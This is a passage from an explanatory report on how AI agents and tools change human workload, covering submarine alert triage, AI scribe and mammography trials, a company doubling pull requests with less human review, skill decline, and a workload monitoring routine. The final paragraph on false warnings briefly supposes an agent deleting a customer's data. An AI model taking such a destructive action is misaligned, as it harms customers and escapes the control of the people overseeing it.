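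The system uses simple rules to estimate load from the vessel's data. It rates load as high if a torpedo is in the water, the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or the submarine has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. It treats deep water and training exercises as signs of low load. As the estimate rises, the system shows the technician fewer low-value alerts and cuts longer explanations to the riskiest step. When communications allow, it can also pass a difficult case to experts on shore.

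The system would estimate the risk of attack separately, because a submarine can be exposed even when conditions are calm. During a routine communications session, the technician has time to spare and the open connection gives attackers a way in, so the system would show her more. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, it would show her less. This distinction is sensible, although a closed connection does not rule out malicious software already on board.

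This kind of trigger can respond before the technician is overloaded, and it needs no calibration when the shift changes. But it estimates the load of the whole room, so an expert and an exhausted newcomer get the same score. Conklin and colleagues also recognise that a technician who sees fewer alerts may become complacent. They propose logging everything the AI handles alone and requiring the technician to review a sample regularly.

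Nobody has yet tested the central claim, that the vessel's data can predict when people will review alerts less well. Conklin and colleagues call it a hypothesis and say the rules need to be calibrated against recorded data and people's performance. They also accept that the vessel's data may add nothing to the confidence scores that existing systems use to select alerts.

### When adaptation is worth its cost

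A rough calculation shows how long a busy period has to last. Let *g* be the seconds of attention the agent saves per minute while it has the extra work, *k* the seconds that switching there and back costs the person, and *a* the share of switches that come when she needs help. If unneeded switches save nothing, the agent has to keep the work for longer than

*t* = *k* / (*a* × *g*)

minutes on average. With a saving of 20 seconds a minute and a cost of 40 seconds, perfect detection gives 2 minutes. If two-thirds of the switches are false alarms, as with the detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, it takes 6. Adaptation therefore suits an approach to landing much better than a burst of five alerts.

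Adjusting the agent's share also requires load that varies in ways the designer can't schedule. A timetable is enough if the busy periods are regular, such as every Monday morning. If every hour is busy, the person needs less work or more colleagues. When a known event or the state of the system gives early warning, it is usually a better first choice than a sensor, because the switch can happen while the person still has attention to notice it. Bodily signals make more sense when people in the same situation differ widely and already wear the equipment for another reason.

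The switch should require as little effort from the person as possible. An agent that takes only new work, shows clearly what it has taken, and finishes what it starts will do less harm when the estimate of her load is wrong. If she must be able to take over the work at once, the designer should also test the agent handing it back while her other tasks are still running.

Before building a system that adapts to the person's load, the designer should try leaving the extra help on all the time. If this does no harm in quiet periods, the system doesn't need to detect busy ones. If it does harm, she can compare adaptive switching with the same number of switches at random times, and keep the sensors only if adaptive switching is clearly better.

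## Checking at work whether the load has fallen

An agent can do well in a trial and still add to people's load a year later. By then, people may be using it for other tasks, the supplier may have changed the software, and managers may expect more. An organisation can tell whether this has happened only by measuring people's work and load while they use the agent. Medicine has some of the best evidence of this kind, because hospitals and screening programmes have run randomised trials during ordinary work.

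### AI scribes

An *AI scribe* records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the medical record. The doctor then checks, edits and signs the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial with 238 doctors. For two months, each doctor either used a scribe (Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot) or wrote notes as usual.

Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time on notes than doctors without a scribe. With DAX the difference was only 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Even the Nabla saving was small. HealthDay reports that doctors using it cut their documentation time by about 41 seconds, while the comparison group cut theirs by 18. If those figures are per note, the 23-second difference saves a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes daily.

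The doctors also rated their task load on a scale from 0 to 400. Compared with the group without a scribe, ratings fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, or 10 and 8 per cent of the scale. Scores for work exhaustion fell too. DAX reduced reported load without saving a detectable amount of time. The trial's researchers want larger studies to confirm the results on load and exhaustion. Doctors with a scribe may also have given better ratings because they knew they had a new tool.

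Still, load could plausibly fall more than time does. In Wickens's theory, listening to a patient and typing a note interfere with each other because both involve language. A scribe lets the doctor listen first and deal with the note afterwards, which can make the conversation easier even if checking the draft takes as long as writing the note used to. But the doctor does have to check, because users of both scribes said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

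In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe another trial, in which 66 doctors and other clinicians in Wisconsin started using a scribe in three waves. The clinicians saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. They also seemed to work less after hours, but converting the data to a standard day had produced some false values, and once the researchers removed the most extreme 3 per cent of readings for this reason, the result was no longer statistically significant. Exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

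People are poor judges of how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most doctors reported saving hours a week, counting only time outside clinic. The logs covered only the heaviest users of the scribe, who would be expected to save the most, so the true gap between logged and reported savings may be larger. Their burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

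Other studies have found less burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, and novelty could have affected the result over such a short period. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. One of its researchers thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout.

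Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 health workers. They have moderate confidence that AI scribes reduce cognitive load and low confidence that they reduce burnout. In the combined results, time pressure and effort fell, but the drop in mental demand was not statistically significant. Each of these three results came from only two studies. Most participants were volunteers who had adopted the tools early, so an organisation that gives everyone a scribe should expect a smaller benefit.

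The review reports very low confidence in the results for AI that reads medical images or supports decisions, and load sometimes rose with these tools. One system that predicted sepsis in children increased clinicians' workload and alert fatigue. A note is also easier to check than a prediction, because the doctor was present at the conversation.

### Fewer mammograms to read

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI estimated the risk in each examination and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the higher-risk examinations. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared the results for 105,915 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening.

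| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |

Radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers. This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields that AI can remove work without making the results worse.

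However, the trial counted readings and did not report how demanding each one was. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from Germany, where radiologists chose whether to use an AI-supported viewer. The AI labelled 59 per cent of the examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still read these, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the rest.

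If radiologists no longer read the examinations labelled normal, they would have 59 per cent fewer to read but save only about 46 per cent of their reading time. The average examination would take a third longer, because the easy ones would be gone. An hour of reading would contain more difficult decisions and fewer short rests between them. These figures are rough, because the label itself may have made radiologists read faster. But they show how an organisation can reduce total work while raising the average load per task.

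The German system also warned radiologists when they found nothing suspicious in an examination that it had classified as highly suspicious. The median reading time for these examinations was 99 seconds, compared with 16 for those labelled normal. Radiologists accepted about half of the warnings they saw, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The warnings added work, though it was evidently worthwhile.

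Reading mammograms is also only a small part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that screen-reading takes up 9 per cent of the working time of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5 per cent of their working time.

More recalls could easily use up that saving. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled. At those timings, recalling one more woman in 60 would cancel the time saved by removing one reading per woman. This would raise the Norwegian recall rate from 3.2 to about 4.9 per cent. The MASAI trial had 83 more recalls with AI. It also had 65 more consensus meetings, in which radiologists discuss a doubtful case, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy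 in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. At the same timings, the extra recalls and meetings would use up about 12 per cent of the time that radiologists saved on reading, but radiologists also found 76 more cancers with AI.

Whether AI reduces workload also depends on where in the process it is used. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, using AI for an additional check increased cancer detection but also raised workload by 6 per cent. The researchers estimated that using it to replace a second human reader in some cases could reduce workload by up to 44 per cent.

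### The "brain fry" survey

Radiologists and doctors in these trials used one AI tool for one part of their job, but many office workers now use several tools for all sorts of tasks. In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, and published the results in Harvard Business Review in March.

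The researchers use the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of AI users said they had experienced it. Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* (the researchers were not from Harvard) reports that a high level of AI oversight went with 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload.

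But according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, the survey also found that workers were less emotionally exhausted when AI replaced repetitive tasks and left time for creative ones. This fits the difference between a scribe, which takes over a tedious task, and a group of agents that someone has to supervise.

People felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with more than three. This doesn't set a limit on the number of agents, because someone can have four tools open and use one at a time, or run ten agents in a single tool. A Spanish version of the article, published by Infobae, instead says that productivity begins to suffer when people use three agents at once.

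The survey can't show that overseeing AI caused the strain. People with demanding jobs may have more AI to oversee, and would have reported more fatigue anyway. Axios quotes Julie Bedard of BCG as saying the problem appeared among people regarded as high performers, who may also have had the most work. All the answers were self-reports, and the question "have you ever experienced this" doesn't distinguish one bad afternoon from strain every working day. BCG also sells advice on adopting AI. The results give an organisation good reason to measure its own staff's load, but they are too weak to determine how many agents each person should have.

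### Why saved time fills up

Even when an agent clearly saves time, people may not get to keep it. Human-factors researchers call this the *law of stretched systems*. When an improvement gives people spare capacity, they or their managers use it to do more work or to work faster, until they are close to their limit again. The law is a generalisation from many cases, so it has exceptions. For example, a manager raises the target because the team is finishing early, or doesn't replace someone who leaves. A colleague sends more requests because the answers now come back within the hour. The developer herself takes on small jobs that were not worth doing by hand.

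Suppose each job takes a person a certain number of minutes, and an agent reduces this by a share *s*. The number of jobs can then grow by

*g* = *s* / (1 − *s*)

before she is as busy as she was at the start. If the agent saves 20 per cent of the time per job, 25 per cent more jobs cancel the saving. If it saves half, the number of jobs has to double. She may be more tired than before even when the minutes come out equal, because she has to switch between more jobs and make more decisions.

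There are signs of this pressure in medicine. In the study where burnout fell after 30 days, clinicians with a scribe were also more likely to agree that they could see extra patients if it was urgent. That is good for patients, but a clinic that regularly adds one 20-minute appointment a day would use up all 20 minutes that the Wisconsin clinicians saved. Their employer has already taken part of the benefit as lower costs. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. A doctor who had a human scribe before may have gained little from the change.

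Incentives can add to the pressure. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the BCG article, mentions companies that reward employees for how much they use AI, or count the lines of code it generates. The Spanish version advises managers not to give employees more work as soon as they automate something, since they will see this as a punishment and stop looking for improvements.

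### A company that asked for twice as much

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that decided in advance to turn the time saved by AI into more output. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A *pull request* is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

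The company met its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the average effect.

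The announcement itself seems to have had little effect. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and then kept growing as she used it more. The gain was much smaller in older code than in newer code, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found in 2025 among developers working on projects they had known for years.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They did work somewhat more, as their average number of active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. But He and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

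Review took most of the strain. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

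| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore kept reviewing carefully. They commented on more pull requests than before, but the increase was roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Automatic reviewers took over much of the remaining work, and their coverage rose from 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

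He and colleagues say that the load per reviewer doubled, but they compare the growth in all pull requests with the growth in reviewers. The increase is closer to 60 per cent if we count only the pull requests that a person reviewed. Neither figure measures cognitive load, because someone who approves twice as many changes without comment may be under more pressure or may simply be clicking more often.

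He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow a change written by AI with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss security holes, breakdowns and code that becomes harder to maintain. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, even allowing for their size, as one would expect if reviewers had become a bottleneck.

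This is one company, with no limit on what it spent on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound on what others can expect. The company also set out to use the time saved for more work, so its results can't show whether people fill that time when nobody asks them to. But a manager who watched only the target, the number of merged pull requests, would have seen the gain in speed and missed that a third of them were now merged without a person having looked at them.

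Using AI to review code also creates more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests, and 89 per cent checked whether the comments AI had left on pull requests were valid. Interviews in the paper suggest that some developers turned to AI because they had too many pull requests to review. Only 13 per cent used it to prioritise pull requests, though that might relieve them more than extra comments they have to check.

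### Do skills decline?

A light load on ordinary days can also hide a heavy one on the day the agent fails, if people have lost practice in the meantime. Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical evidence on this in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The best-known example concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a different study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before they had such software, but in only 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it after they had begun to use it routinely.

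A fall of a fifth is large, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a single before-and-after study, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed as well. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs testing. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none, rather than lost any skill. That habit might disappear after a few days without the software, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

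The software can be worth keeping even if skills decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they get the software, and afterwards in 36 per cent with it and 22 per cent without it. They find more overall as long as they have the software for at least 43 per cent of their patients. But patients examined when the system is down are still worse off, and some jobs depend on how people perform at such times. Pilots and nuclear plant operators, for example, mostly need their manual skills in an emergency.

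The study measured how many adenomas doctors found, but not how hard they had to work to find them. The idea that lost practice also makes manual work more tiring is still mainly Bainbridge's argument, supported by what is known about novices. The argument is reasonable, and an organisation can easily test it by asking people to rate their load when they work without the agent.

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by its wrong advice. Regular practice on real cases is probably a better safeguard, though it uses some of the time the agent saves.

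### A monitoring routine

The Wisconsin hospitals monitor their AI scribe because the supplier can change it without telling them. Every two weeks, Afshar and Baumann's team tests whether measures such as the time clinicians spend on notes have shifted significantly. If they have, the team looks for the cause with the people who run the clinics. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) sets out procedures for monitoring this kind of software in routine care.

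The test compares the change in workload among people who have an agent with the change among people who don't, over the same period. Suppose developers with agents go from 3 to 5 hours of evening work a week, while colleagues without agents go from 3 to 4.5 because a deadline is near. The agents then account for about half an hour of the increase, and the deadline for the rest. This works only while some people don't have the agent, so an organisation should introduce it in stages, as the Wisconsin trial did. It should also start measuring at least a month before the first group gets the agent, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards.

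The routine in the table is for a team of developers who supervise coding agents. The intervals and responses are suggestions based on the evidence about each kind of problem, and other jobs will need different ones.

| What to record | How often | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished jobs, working hours, evening and weekend work | Every two weeks | Output and hours rise together | Accept fewer new jobs |
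| How long agents wait for an answer, and how busy reviewers are | Every two weeks | Waits grow, or reviewers are busy more than 70 per cent of the time | Fewer agents per person |
| Corrections to the agents' work, and faults found later | Every two weeks | Either one rises | Go back to the earlier version, or let agents do less without approval |
| Load ratings for a few randomly chosen tasks and for the whole day | One week a month | Tasks feel lighter but days don't | Fewer jobs |
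| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Monthly, for the whole team | The share falls | Compare busy and quiet hours |
| Speed, errors and load when working without agents | Every three months | People do worse than at the start | More work by hand |

If people rate each task as lighter but the day as heavier, the agent is helping and they have too much to do. If they rate each task as heavier, giving them fewer jobs will make the problem less frequent but won't fix it. In that case, high time pressure on NASA-TLX suggests too many requests, while high mental demand may mean that the agent's work is hard to check, which calls for clearer reports or a lower degree of automation.

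Planted errors can help a manager decide whether reviewers should supervise fewer agents or do more of the work themselves. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in quiet hours and 45 per cent in busy ones. They know how to find the errors but lack the time or attention, so each of them should supervise fewer agents. If they catch 45 per cent at any hour, supervising fewer agents is unlikely to help much. The reviewers may trust the agents too much or no longer understand the code well enough, and should make more of the decisions and write more of the code themselves. Telling these cases apart takes a few months of results from the whole team, because only a few dozen errors are planted each month.

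A manager who reacts to every change will often be reacting to chance. Six measures checked every two weeks give 156 results a year. If each result has a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual when nothing has changed, there will be about eight false warnings a year. Waiting until the same measure looks unusual in two consecutive periods reduces this to less than one a year, if the periods are independent. It also delays the response by two weeks, which is acceptable for a gradual rise in evening work but not for an agent that has deleted a customer's data. After a serious incident, the manager should restrict the agent at once and investigate afterwards.

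The manager should also test whether supervising fewer agents helps. If reviewers seem overloaded, half of them could supervise one agent fewer for a month while the others carry on as before, with the same amount of work expected per agent. If waits and load ratings fall and reviewers catch more planted errors only in the group with fewer agents, the lower limit should apply to everyone. If the two groups have similar results, the number of agents was probably not the main problem, and the first group can return to their usual number while the manager looks at deadlines, staffing and meetings.
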